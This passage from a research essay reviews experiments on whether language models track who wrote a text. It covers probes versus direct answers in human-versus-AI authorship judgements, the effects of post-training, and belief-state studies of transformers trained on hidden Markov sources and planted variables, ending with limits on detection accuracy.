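All scores in the table are d', and both sets of answers come from the same plain prompt. The median probe ordered 83% of chat message pairs and 97% of newspaper segment pairs correctly. But when asked directly, the post-trained Qwen3 8B ordered only 24% of the newspaper pairs correctly.

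The thresholds were badly placed too. In 23 of the 36 combinations of model and corpus, counting base and post-trained versions separately, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts. The negative d' values therefore describe the model's graded preferences and do not mean that it gave many different wrong answers.

On the chats, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns, adjectives and low readability as signs of AI authorship. But in this corpus, long words and adjectives were more typical of the students. Laubrock suggests that the models may have learned an outdated stereotype, since earlier assistants did write formally and much of the text about AI writing describes those assistants. The data do not allow a direct test of this explanation.

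Post-training lowered d' by 0.34 on average (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.56). The average fell in all six families, though only slightly in two. Across three wordings of the prompt, the average fall was 0.29, but only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and corpus got worse with every wording. Ackerman and Panickssery had found the opposite for self-recognition, where the chat version of Llama 3 8B could recognise its own output but the base version could not. Post-training may make a model better at recognising its own output and worse at recognising AI text in general, since these are different tasks.

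Labelled examples in the prompt partly corrected the answers. With 16 examples, d' rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chats and 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. On the chats, it rose from −0.68 to 0.15 for the base Qwen3 8B and from −0.80 to −0.17 for its post-trained version. Because the examples came from other sources, they gave the model information only about which features go with which label, not about who wrote the text it was judging. Part of the original failure was therefore in matching features to labels. The post-trained models still did worse than their base versions in all five comparisons, so the examples did not undo the effect of post-training.

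### How the models used a stated base rate

Laubrock also told the models what share of the texts came from an AI. Raising this share from 20% to 80% changes the prior odds of an AI author from 1:4 to 4:1. By Bayes' rule, this multiplies the posterior odds by 16, whatever the text's style. The log odds should therefore rise by 4 bits, or $\ln 16 = 2.77$ nats, the unit Laubrock uses.

The base models shifted too little, by 0.18 to 1.40 nats. Five of the six post-trained models shifted too much, by 3.67 to 10.93 nats. At the top of that range, a model's odds change more than 50,000-fold when they should change sixteenfold. The sixth, OLMo 3, shifted by about 1.2 nats both before and after post-training.

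In the post-trained models, the shift also varied from text to text and depended on the wording of the sentence. For Gemma 3 4B, it was 10.65 nats when the sentence named the AI share first and 5.61 when it named the human share first. Laubrock speculates that the sentence worked partly as a hint about the expected answer in these models. Post-training also made the log odds more extreme in general, which accounts for some of the difference.

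These results matter for conditioning because the probability of an AI author depends on how common AI authors are. But the results measure how a model uses a sentence about base rates when it answers a question, and it may use the frequencies it learned in pretraining differently.

### Where post-training changed the answers

To find which layers were responsible, Laubrock stitched the lower layers of one version of a model to the upper layers of another. On the textbook summaries, the Apertus base model had a d' of 0.43, and supervised fine-tuning, the first stage of post-training, reduced it to −0.04. A hybrid with the first 8 of 32 layers from the base model and the rest from the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, while the opposite hybrid scored −0.50. The model's ability to make the judgement therefore depended on the early layers, so the change cannot have been confined to the last few.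 However, both hybrids scored outside the range of the original models, so mixing the layers must have had effects of its own.

Laubrock used activation patching to locate the change within the prompt, replacing one version's states at selected positions with those the other version had computed there. At layer 16, replacing the states of the text had almost no effect. Replacing the states at the positions after the text, which hold the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the full difference between the versions in both Apertus and OLMo 2. In the lower half of Apertus, the states of the text carried part of the difference, from about a fifth to nearly two thirds depending on the layer and the direction of the exchange, but in OLMo 2 they carried none of it at any layer.

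So by the middle of the network, the difference between good and bad answers was mostly at positions that exist because someone asked a question, and a model that is only continuing a text never computes those positions.

Post-training can also make a model's answers reflect information it already holds. Laubrock asked models whether negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on all six base models perfectly separated true statements from false ones, but the Apertus base model's answers had a d' of −0.88. After supervised fine-tuning, the d' was 4.54, the highest value the test could measure.

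The fine-tuning data may explain why truth improved and authorship did not. Among the 939,344 conversations used to fine-tune OLMo 2, Laubrock found 2,685 requests to judge whether a statement was true and none to judge whether a human or an AI had written a text. The search matched fixed word patterns, so it could have missed some requests.

### Teaching the answer with 2,000 labels

Laubrock tested this explanation by training the OLMo 2 base model on 20,000 ordinary conversations, with or without 1,994 added judgements of German news texts. The labels on these judgements were correct in one condition and random in another.

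| Test texts | d' with no added judgements | d' with random labels | d' with correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New texts from the same news collection | −0.30 | 0.13 | 4.28 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | −0.06 | 2.18 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 0.03 | 1.39 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.21 | −0.58 |

Training on correct labels greatly improved the answers on the first three kinds of text, even though GPT-5.4 and ChatGPT, which wrote the newspaper and textbook texts, had written none of the training examples. The results of probes on the activations at the text hardly changed. The model had already encoded the necessary information, and about 2,000 labels were enough to connect that information to the answer.

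On the chats, training on the same labels made the answers worse than chance. Laubrock had predicted that the answers would follow the cues for AI-written news. A probe trained on news in the base model, before fine-tuning, also ranked the chats the wrong way round. Its scores for individual messages correlated at 0.68 with the answers of models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of models trained on random labels. The fine-tuned models were applying the news cues to chats, where those cues pointed the other way.

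This experiment does not show what caused the decline in the official post-trained models. Training on the ordinary conversations alone did not reproduce the decline, perhaps because they were only about 2% of the original data and Laubrock updated a small set of added weights instead of the whole network.

### What a successful probe leaves open

The same results also weaken the case for an author model. A classifier that used only word frequencies matched or beat the probes on all three corpora. On the chats, a probe on the average of the text's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the first layer, reached a d' of 1.48. The authorship information was therefore available before the network had processed anything. A probe can recover style from any model that retains the words of a text, whether or not the model has inferred an author. Laubrock describes the results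 as a readout of ordinary cues, not of a deep representation of authorship.

The probes did not find one property that marks AI authorship everywhere, either. In the Gemma and Qwen models, probes trained on the newspaper segments ranked the chats in the wrong order, with a median d' of about −0.5. Probes trained on the chats ranked the newspaper segments correctly, but weakly. Word-frequency classifiers trained on news also reversed on the chats, so the reversal comes from the texts and not from a peculiarity of the networks. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives a general reason why a distinction that holds in one setting may fail in another. An AI system's output depends on its version, its prompt and any later revision, among other things, and human writing changes too.

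A d' below zero could mean that the model has a single variable for AI authorship and reads it backwards. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) shows that something like this is possible. In three models, it found directions that detect a concept but push behaviour the opposite way when added to the activations. But a model that applied one fixed rule to every text, such as "formal writing comes from an AI", would also score below zero wherever the rule is false. Laubrock's data fit a fixed rule at least as well as they fit a variable read backwards.

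The training study suggests the same thing. If OLMo 2 had a general variable for AI authorship, fine-tuning could have linked the word "AI" to it, and the answers on the chats should have improved along with the rest, but they got worse. This does not prove that no such variable exists, because the news cues may have been easier to use in fine-tuning. A good predictor would not necessarily need one, either. An AI system imitating a student's chat message and one writing a newspaper article have little in common as authors, so a predictor could treat them as two types without grouping them as AI.

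All of this evidence comes from fairly small models that had to answer in one word, without reasoning first. In Villuri and colleagues' experiment, reasoning raised the smallest model's accuracy to 90%, compared with 81% from correcting the threshold. Laubrock asked about authorship only in German, and the newspaper segments came from just 14 articles. Other researchers cannot rerun the authorship tests on the same texts, because the newspaper articles are confidential, the textbooks are under copyright and the students have not consented to publication. The negated statements are public, and tests on them show the same gap between probes and answers.

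### Is the answer not itself a prediction?

One can object that this reply wrongly separates classification from prediction. A model that answers "human" or "AI" is predicting the next token, just as it does when it continues an essay. If the correct answer was "AI" and the model gave "human" the higher probability, it made a bad prediction. A predictor that inferred authors as well as the mathematics requires would not make this mistake.

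This would be right if the training text contained many such questions with truthful answers, but that text rarely identifies AI authors. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran a detector on 186,000 online newspaper articles and estimated that AI had written at least part of about 9% of them. It also checked 200 of the flagged articles by hand and found that 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed the use of AI. At these rates, about one article in 200 would carry a publisher's disclosure. People also seldom state that a human wrote a text, since until recently nobody would have thought otherwise.

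Even where labels exist, they contribute little to the loss. Suppose every document is 1,000 tokens long, and one in a thousand ends with a truthful label, "human" or "AI", each equally common. A model that always gets the label right saves 1 bit per million tokens compared with one that guesses. Over the same million tokens, inferring whether Ann or Bob is writing saves about 277,000 bits, or nearly 2,000 if they differ at only one token in a hundred. Training therefore rewards a model much more for using author information to predict ordinary words than for connecting it to the words "human" and "AI".

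Many of the labels that do exist are guesses, such as a stranger's reply when someone on a forum asks whether an AI wrote a post. Log loss rewards a model for predicting the reply, whether or not it is true. Laubrock notes that human readers are often close to chance at this judgement, and some rely on misleading cues. If the stranger would call an AI text "human", the ideal predictor would predict "human", even if it had exact information about who wrote the post. *Know Thyself?* also raises the possibility that developers trained some commercial models to avoid recognising their own text. In that case, those models' answers would reflect a policy and not a prediction about pretraining text.

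Linguists already treat the two kinds of evidence as separate measurements. They can compare the probabilities a model gives to a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, or ask it which sentence is grammatical. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) argues that asking the model cannot replace comparing probabilities. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) warns that the demands of a question can hide what a small model can do.

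The objection still has some force. A predictor with the lowest possible loss on text that included truthful labels would answer correctly in those contexts, as far as the evidence in the text allowed. A model that fails there falls short of this ideal, and the shortfall may not be confined to the link between author information and the answer. The model may also have failed to learn inferences about authors that would have improved its ordinary predictions only slightly. Testing this would require measuring those predictions directly, for example by checking whether evidence about an author early in a text changes the probabilities of later words that depend on who is writing.

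## What controlled experiments show about hidden sources inside transformers

It is hard to check whether a transformer's activations contain the author posterior for ordinary text, because nobody knows the true posterior for a web page. Researchers have instead trained transformers on artificial sources, for which they can calculate the exact posterior after every token, and then looked for it in the activations.

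### A source with three hidden states

Most of this work follows *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream*, in which Shai, Marzen and colleagues trained small transformers on text from hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model is always in one of several hidden states. At each step it stays in that state or moves to another, and emits a token, with fixed probabilities. Their main example, Mess3, has three states, each with its own token: A, B or C. It stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the other two with probability 0.05. The resulting state emits its own token with probability 0.85 and each of the other two with probability 0.075.

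An observer who knows these numbers can keep an exact belief state. If $\eta$ is the row of three probabilities before a new letter $x$, the row afterwards is

$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where row $i$, column $j$ of the table $T^{(x)}$ holds the probability that a source in state $i$ moves to state $j$ and emits $x$. The denominator makes the result sum to one. After a single A, for example, state A has probability 0.85. The source may then move, so the chance that it is in state A at the next step is 0.85 × 0.9 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.77. If that step produces a B, Bayes' rule lowers state A to 0.36 and raises state B to 0.59.

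| Letters so far | Belief in states A, B, C | Forecast for letters A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| A | 0.85, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.67, 0.16, 0.16 |
| AA | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.76, 0.12, 0.12 |
| AB | 0.36, 0.59, 0.05 | 0.35, 0.50, 0.15 |
| BA | 0.59, 0.36, 0.05 | 0.50, 0.35, 0.15 |

The order of the letters matters here, unlike with Ann and Bob, because recent letters are better evidence of the current state than older ones. Each belief is a point in a triangle whose corners stand for certainty about one state. Every new letter shrinks the whole triangle towards one corner, so the beliefs an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern made of smaller copies of itself.

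The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, and its only input was the letters. After training, Shai, Marzen and colleagues used linear regression to fit a map $b\approx Wa+c$ from the final activations $a$ to the true beliefs $b$. The mapped activations reproduced the fractal, which sharpened gradually over training and also appeared in data not used in the fit. When the researchers shuffled the pairing of beliefs and texts, the pattern collapsed to a point.

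In Mess3, though, the belief can be calculated from the next-letter forecast. If the belief in state A is $p$, the next letter is A with probability $0.114+0.659p$, so a network that computed only its next forecast would show the same fractal. A second source makes it possible to distinguish beliefs from forecasts. It emits two random bits, then a third bit that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match, and repeats. The second bit is random whatever the first was, but a predictor must retain the first bit to predict the third. Distances between the network's states matched distances between the true beliefs with an R² (the share of variation that a fit explains) of 0.95, and distances between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31. So the network kept more information than its next prediction required. No single layer held these beliefs, and the regression recovered them only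 from all the layers together.

This is good evidence for the decoding claim, but it doesn't test the causal claim, because the researchers never altered a belief to see whether the predictions changed. They also mention a transformer with hand-chosen weights that predicts the second source perfectly without representing its beliefs linearly. Low loss therefore doesn't require the linear form, even though ordinary training produced it.

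These sources also differ from authors. Mess3 is one source whose state keeps changing, while an author is more like a choice among sources, made once before the text begins. Shai, Marzen and colleagues expect that a language model has to infer both which user is writing and what state that user is in, but their experiments covered only inference of the state.

### Several hidden variables at once

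A predictor that has to infer several independent traits could keep either one joint belief over every combination of them or a separate estimate of each. *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026) tested which of these a transformer learns.

In one experiment, five hidden processes ran in parallel, and their five outputs were merged at each step into one token from a vocabulary of 432. The network received no indication in the data that each token combined five symbols. Each process has three states, so describing a belief about it takes two numbers. Five separate beliefs therefore take up 10 dimensions, while a joint belief over all combinations of states takes up $3^5-1=242$.

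Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the trained network's activations, whereas the joint belief would have needed 135. Networks with a residual stream four times as wide, which had ample room for the joint belief, gave similar results. The subspaces for the five processes were also nearly at right angles. Their separate dimensions added up to 14, and together they needed 12, so they shared few directions.

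The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones. An observer who cannot tell which tokens are noise should hold correlated beliefs about the five processes, so estimating each process separately loses information. The networks still reached the 10-dimensional form within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to it when one token in five was replaced, but with more noise their representations spread into more dimensions later in training.

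If language models have the same bias, they may well keep separate variables for an author's region, profession and mood, and none for the author as a whole. They might do so even where the traits are correlated and pooling them would predict slightly better. But these experiments also rely on decoding, and in all five processes the belief corresponds one-to-one with the forecast for that process's next symbol, so the results can't distinguish beliefs about hidden states from forecasts.

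### Changing a belief and checking the predictions

Testing the causal claim requires an intervention, and *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) describes one close to the question about authors. The data consist of three-token groups in random order, with one token as the common cause of the other two. One can read each group as a signature (Ann or Bob), a spelling (British or American) and a quotation mark (single or double), where each habit matches the writer with probability 0.8. After a British spelling, the odds on Ann are 4 to 1 and the chance of single quotation marks is 0.68. Mohammadpour and Franke used three such alphabets, with matching probabilities of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and trained 45 networks of 4,051 parameters each.

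In every network, a single direction in the residual stream indicated which writer the evidence favoured. If the network uses this direction as a posterior over writers, then pushing the activations along it should change the predictions for the signature and the other habit together. A push equivalent to one more token of evidence for Ann should raise her odds to 16 to 1 and the probability of single quotation marks to 0.76. The push changed the odds slightly less than a real token would have, but the prediction for the other habit changed by the amount Bayes' rule gives for the new odds.

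This distinguishes a shared total from separate totals for each habit, so these tiny networks satisfy the causal claim very clearly. However, the direction does not hold the whole posterior. It takes only three values, depending on whether the evidence favours one writer, favours the other or cancels out, and a second agreeing token does not change it. The network accounts for the strength of the evidence in its final normalisation step, which amplifies the signal according to how many tokens it has read. A probe on that direction alone would have suggested that the network couldn't tell weak evidence from strong.

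The training data also gave the network many truthful labels, which real text rarely does, because signatures were ordinary tokens it had to predict. For one alphabet in each network, training left out the signature whenever it came last. The networks still predicted these final signatures far better than chance, but they gave too little weight to the combined evidence when two habits agreed.

In *Beliefs in feedback*, Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026) edited transformers' beliefs about two artificial agents that react to each other's outputs, as two people do in a chat. They prove that an observer can track the agents with two separate beliefs if the agents' hidden states start out uncorrelated. Their transformers did this, and linear probes recovered both beliefs with an R² of at least 0.992. They then replaced the belief about one agent with a belief taken from a different text.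 This closed about 98% of the gap between the unedited predictions and the exact Bayesian forecast for the new pair of beliefs. This kind of edit did not work well for some other processes they tried.

An observer needs to see both agents' outputs to keep its beliefs about each agent separate. When Ehrlich and colleagues hid one agent's outputs, the ideal observer's beliefs about the two agents were no longer separable, and representing them took about 22 dimensions instead of 8. The networks' activations also used more dimensions, rising from 16 to 27 on average. Much real text shows only one side of an exchange, such as a reply without the message it answers, so an author's state may be harder to isolate in such text.

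### Pretrained models reading an unfamiliar source

All these networks were trained only on the source being studied. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, instead gave sequences from 40 hidden Markov models to six ordinary language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. Each prompt was a string of 20,000 letters, such as "F Q V F Q", with no explanation. The researchers had designed 30 of the 40 sources, so those were almost certainly not in the models' training data.

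The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. On the last 5,000 letters, linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99, depending on the source and the model. For two of the four families of sources, the activations clearly contained more information about the beliefs than the next-letter forecast could explain. When Balcells and colleagues wrote a different belief into the last ten positions, in the final third of the layers, the models' predictions changed to fit the new belief. Writing in an unrelated belief did not have this effect.

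That supports the causal claim for the next letter. But every belief implies a forecast, so the edit may have worked by changing that forecast. Whether the rest of the belief affects later predictions is still unknown.

Qwen3.5-9B's predictions were typically about as accurate as those of a predictor that sees only the last three to five letters. Decoders trained on the model's intermediate layers usually predicted the source better than the model's own output did. So a model can hold more information about a source than it uses, even in plain next-token prediction. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 read a series of numbers whose average jumped from 300 to 700 after a thousand entries, and its activations moved to reflect the new average.

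### A variable planted in ordinary prose

Strings of letters lack topic, grammar and the many other hidden variables of prose. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) presents a way to keep these variables and still know the exact posterior.

A teacher model, Gemma 2 2B, generated the text while Jerpelea steered it by adding one of eight directions to its activations. The directions came from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into thousands of features. Jerpelea chose eight that were unrelated to each other and hard to spot in the output. A Markov chain with eight states arranged in a ring determined which direction was active. At each token, the chain stayed in its current state with probability 0.95 and otherwise moved to one of the two neighbouring states, so a state lasted about 20 tokens on average. This process produced 400,000 documents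 of 256 tokens each, which look like ordinary, slightly rambling web text.

After each token, Jerpelea recomputed the teacher's stored activations without steering. The next token therefore depended only on the visible text and the current state, which makes exact inference possible. An ideal observer who knows the chain and the teacher's probabilities under each direction updates its belief by

$$b_t(j)\;\propto\;\sum_i b_{t-1}(i)\,T_{ij}\;P_j(x_t\mid x_{<t}),$$

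where $T_{ij}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and $P_j$ is the teacher's distribution when direction $j$ is active. This observer names the right state 76.2% of the time. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

Jerpelea then trained a student, a transformer with 110 million parameters, on the text alone. At the best layer, a linear probe predicted the ideal observer's posterior with an R² of 0.49, and the probe's top prediction was the true state 57.7% of the time. That accuracy is 71% of the way from guessing to the accuracy of the ideal observer, which used the teacher's exact output probabilities for each state.

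| Student | Text it was trained on | R² against the ideal posterior | Names the right state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main student | Steered, with moves to neighbouring states | 0.49 | 57.7% |
| Jumping control | Steered, with jumps to any other state | 0.41 | 52% |
| Unsteered control | Ordinary text from the same teacher | Low | Above chance |

Jerpelea tested all three on the same documents. The unsteered control could predict the state weakly because the eight directions are features of normal language. Its low R² shows that the main student's result depends on training with the planted variable.

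The jumping control, which matters more for interpreting the result, was trained on the same eight states for just as long but had no way to learn which states are neighbours. It still reached an R² of 0.41. Most of what the probe recovered therefore requires a network only to detect which direction is affecting the current words. Knowledge of the ring can account for the remaining 0.08. Jerpelea checked this by looking only at the start of each document, before the first change of state, where knowing the ring would not help even an ideal observer. The two students' curves coincided there.

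As evidence that transformers learn a source's full dynamics, 0.08 is modest. The stretch before the first change is more relevant to authorship, since a text's author usually stays the same for more than 20 tokens. But a posterior is also hardest to distinguish from style cues in that stretch. A network that only averaged the stylistic traces in recent words would do well there, and Laubrock's probes on German chats did slightly better on averaged input embeddings than on deeper activations.

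Jerpelea has one result that recognising styles can't explain. Jerpelea averaged the main student's activations for each state, using only tokens from before the first change, and searched for a plane in which the eight averages form a circle in the order of the ring. This pattern accounted for 38% of the variation between the averages, and the true order fitted best out of all 2,520 possible orders. In the controls, the true order fitted no better than a typical one. So the main student had learned how the states relate to each other as well as what each one looks like. The restriction to early tokens was essential because averages over whole documents also form a ring, which could come from traces of the previous state, always a neighbour of the current one.

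These results all come from decoding. Jerpelea did not edit the student's activations, so the study does not show whether the student's predictions depend on the belief that the probe found.

### Signs of authorship in larger models

For real authorship, researchers have only labels, with no known posterior to compare against. *LLM Self-Recognition* used 8,192 BBC news articles, each with one summary published by the BBC and one written by the model under test, a Llama or Ministral model with 1 to 8 billion parameters. A linear classifier on the model's averaged activations correctly identified which summary was the model's at least 98.6% of the time, without seeing the article. Excluding the first layer, accuracy differed by at most 1.2 points between a model's best and worst layers. Removing capitals and punctuation and matching the summaries' lengths changed accuracy by less than half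 a point.

The term "self-recognition" may be too strong. The classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B's own summaries was 98.0% accurate on those and 98.7% accurate when Ministral had written the AI summaries. It may have learned to recognise AI text in general, or the BBC's house style. The classifier for Ministral transferred less well, scoring 77–81% on text by the Llama models.

By contrast, ranking the summaries by the token probabilities the Llama models assigned without the article was close to chance. Their predictions could still have depended on the author. A predictor that detects that a journalist is writing will predict the journalist's text better too, so adapting to the author can raise the probability of both kinds of text. The experiment supports the decoding claim for a two-way label but does not test the other two claims.

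A second experiment in *LLM Self-Recognition* created artificial authors, somewhat as Jerpelea did. Copies of one model wrote texts, each with a different random vector added to its activations. In each vector, 99.7% of the entries were zero. When an unsteered copy of Llama 3.1 8B read these texts, its activations shifted towards the vector used to generate each one. Choosing whichever of two vectors was closer to the activations identified the source 84.6% of the time without any training, and a trained classifier reached 99.1%. Adding such a vector changes what a model writes. If reading a text reproduces some of the vector in the model's activations, the model might continue writing in the same way, which would be a causal effect of authorship on prediction. Nobody has tested this yet, though the experiment would be fairly easy.

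In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) did intervene, but on an encoder, which reads a whole passage in both directions and does not predict the next token. The model had learned to give high similarity scores to academic passages by the same group of authors. One version averaged its states over all tokens before comparing two passages, and another compared the passages token by token. The token-by-token version found a matching passage among its top 20 results about four times as often as the averaging version.

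Probes could not explain that gap. Word length, punctuation and the frequency of words such as "the" were equally easy to decode from both versions, and from an encoder never trained on authorship. To find where the models used author information, Kulumba and colleagues replaced one layer's states for a passage by the wrong authors with those for a passage by the right authors. The averaging version then mostly ranked the passages correctly when the replacement was at layer 10 or later, but the token-by-token version did so only at layer 16 or later. So with real authors too, probes did not show which information the model used.

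That is causal evidence about attribution, but it provides little evidence about how a model continues a text. The experiment also replaced everything in a layer, including information about the topic, so it can't isolate an author variable. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) describes a more selective test that uses demographic groups. The test replaces the output of a few attention components with their output for a different group. The edit succeeds only if the model's predicted survey answers move closer to that group's real answers. However, the prompt states the group, so the model doesn't have to infer it from anyone's writing.

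### How close a planted variable comes to an author

The experiments support the three claims to different degrees.

| Study | Hidden quantity | Behavioural claim | Decoding claim | Causal claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* | State of one source | Partly | Yes | Not tested |
| Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues | States of five processes | Partly | Yes | Not tested |
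| Mohammadpour and Franke | Common cause of two tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ehrlich and colleagues | States of interacting agents | Yes | Yes | Yes, for some processes |
| Balcells and colleagues | State of an unfamiliar source | Partly | Yes | For the next token |
| Jerpelea | Planted state in prose | Not tested | In part | Not tested |
| *LLM Self-Recognition* | Own text or human text | Not tested | Yes, for the label | Not tested |
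| Kulumba and colleagues | Group of academic authors | Does not apply | Style features only | For attribution only |

The causal results all come from experiments with artificial symbols, while the results on prose concern only decoding or attribution. Jerpelea's planted variable comes closest to connecting the two, so it matters how much that variable resembles an author.

Jerpelea estimates that the hidden state contributes 0.05 to 0.1 nats (0.07 to 0.14 bits) of evidence per token. If that means how much knowing the state reduces prediction loss, it is a quarter to a half of the reduction from knowing the author for Ann and Bob. An average stay of 20 tokens then provides 1.4 to 2.9 bits, just short of the 3 bits needed to pick one of eight equally likely states. This fits with an ideal observer being right only three quarters of the time. An author who left equally faint traces but never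 changed would be easier to identify. If the evidence simply adds up, 21 to 42 tokens would provide the 3 bits, and the rest of the document would confirm the answer. In this respect, the experiment probably understates how well a network could track a real author.

In other respects, the experiment gives the model more to learn from than ordinary prose would. Each of the eight states governed about 13 million tokens of the training text, far more than most people ever publish. Per token, the planted evidence is roughly 25 to 50 times the reduction in loss a predictor would get from knowing whether Ann or Bob was writing, if they differed at only one token in a hundred.

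The largest difference is that a steering direction biases word choice for a while and is then replaced by an unrelated one, while an author's beliefs and aims persist. A student that tracks the planted variable can follow a faint, shifting style through ordinary prose. Testing Andreas's claim about beliefs and goals would require a planted author who knows or wants something, and a check of whether changing the student's estimate of that author changes what the student predicts the author will say.

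## What a low detection score can and cannot rule out

Most evidence about how well models identify real authors comes from asking them who wrote a text. A poor score may mean that the model does not track authors, that the text contains too little evidence for anyone to tell who wrote it, or that the question fails to elicit information the model has.

### The best possible score

Even an ideal observer, which knows exactly how probable every text is from each kind of author, makes mistakes when both kinds could have written the same text. *Who Wrote This?* derives the limit. Suppose half of the texts come from humans and half from AIs, and write $P_H(x)$ and $P_A(x)$ for the probability that each source produces the text $x$. The ideal observer names the source with the higher probability, so its accuracy is

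$$\frac12\sum_x\max\{P_H(x),P_A(x)\}=\frac{1+\mathrm{TV}}{2},\qquad \mathrm{TV}=\frac12\sum_x|P_H(x)-P_A(x)|.$$

The total variation distance (TV) between the two sources is 0 if they have the same distribution of texts and 1 if no text could come from both. It sets an upper limit on every detector's score.

Suppose humans write 1 with probability 0.50 and AIs with probability 0.51, independently at every token. With a single token, the best strategy is to answer "AI" for a 1 and "human" for a 0, which has an accuracy of (0.51 + 0.50)/2, or 50.5%. For longer texts, the ideal observer counts the 1s and answers "AI" if they make up more than 50.5% of the tokens.

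| Tokens read | Total variation | Best accuracy | d' | Bits saved in total by knowing the author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 50.5% | 0.02 | 0.00007 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 54% | 0.2 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.25 | 62% | 0.6 | 0.07 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 84% | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 100,000 | 0.998 | 99.9% | 6.3 | 7 |

A predictor with a perfect model of both authors would therefore identify the author correctly about 54% of the time on texts of 100 tokens. In a test with a few hundred texts, researchers usually could not distinguish this accuracy from chance. For about two texts in three, the predictor's posterior probability of an AI author would lie between 45% and 55%, so it should predict a continuation close to an even mixture of what a human and an AI would write.

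The last column compares a predictor that knows the author with one that always gives a 1 the average probability of 0.505. If $H(q)$ is the expected loss on a token that is 1 with probability $q$, the saving per token is

$$H(0.505)-\tfrac12\big[H(0.50)+H(0.51)\big]\approx 0.00007\text{ bits}.$$

That is nearly 4,000 times smaller than the saving for Ann and Bob. A trained model could easily fail to learn such a small difference and still be an excellent predictor. So a model that infers authors perfectly can score only 54% on these texts, while a good predictor that doesn't infer them at all can score 50%.

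An AI and a human may differ more in later text than in the text so far. An AI could write almost exactly like a human for 100 tokens and then write something that no human would. The first 100 tokens would contain almost no evidence about the author, so even the ideal predictor would still give about even odds that an AI was writing. Its loss on the AI's continuation would then be about 1 bit higher than that of a predictor that knew the author.

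Varshney, Keskar and Socher (2020) connected detection with prediction for long texts in *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models*. Suppose tokens are independent and a detector may wrongly flag a fixed share of human texts. The share of AI texts that the best such detector misses then shrinks roughly as $2^{-nD}$, where $n$ is the number of tokens and $D$ is the extra loss per token, in bits, from predicting human text with the AI's probabilities. In the example above, $D$ is 0.00029 bits, so the miss rate eventually halves about every 3,500 tokens. If the human were Ann and the AI were Bob, $D$ would be 1.2 bits, and the miss rate would more than halve with every token.

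Varshney and colleagues concluded that better predictors write text that is harder to detect. Their conclusion applies to text sampled directly from a predictor. Most AI text now comes from post-trained assistants, so a lower pretraining loss does not necessarily make their prose more human.

We can't calculate the ceiling for real prose because we don't know $P_H$ and $P_A$. Any judge's accuracy is a lower bound on the ceiling, so a low score doesn't show that the ceiling is low. On Laubrock's 25-word German chat messages, a detector trained on AI-edited English ordered only 57% of pairs correctly, but human readers reached 82%, and a word-frequency classifier trained on other chats from the same collection reached about 89%. The models' below-chance answers on these chats therefore can't be due to a lack of evidence in the text.

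A ceiling for one collection may not hold for another, because human and AI writing both vary with the setting.

### How the test affects the score

In *AI Has an Eye for AI* (June 2026), the blogger n8programs tested how well successive models could judge whether a passage was written by a human or an AI, using 100 passages, half of each kind. The prompt asked for a one-word answer, and reasoning was off where the model allowed it. The detection company Pangram funded the test with credits to run the models. Its chief executive had suggested the idea, and the passages came from a Pangram dataset.

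GPT-4 was right 52% of the time without examples and 85% of the time with four labelled examples of each class in the prompt. That gain is much larger than the margin of error, which is up to ten points for a score on 100 passages. By early 2026, the newest GPT and Claude models scored above 90% without examples. The passages therefore contained enough evidence to classify most of them correctly, so a lack of evidence cannot explain GPT-4's 52%.

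n8programs attributes GPT-4's weakness to its training data, which predates most AI writing on the web. Accuracy without examples rose with almost every generation of models. With examples, it stayed nearly flat after about GPT-5.1, apart from a rise to 99% with GPT-5.5. This is the pattern one would expect if older models could tell the two kinds of writing apart but had not learned which kind was AI. Newer models also had different post-training, though, and the test cannot separate its effect from that of the pretraining data.

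n8programs then selected 1,526 passages that had each fooled another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, twice. Without examples or reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 87% on them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 73%. With eight examples of each class, they scored 96% and 94%. Most of the original gap between the two models therefore came from something that 16 examples could supply.

The examples may have shown a model how to label a distinction it already made, or they may have led it to use a cue it had not used before. Only the first would mean that the model was already tracking authorship. In both cases, the score without examples understates what the model can do with the text.

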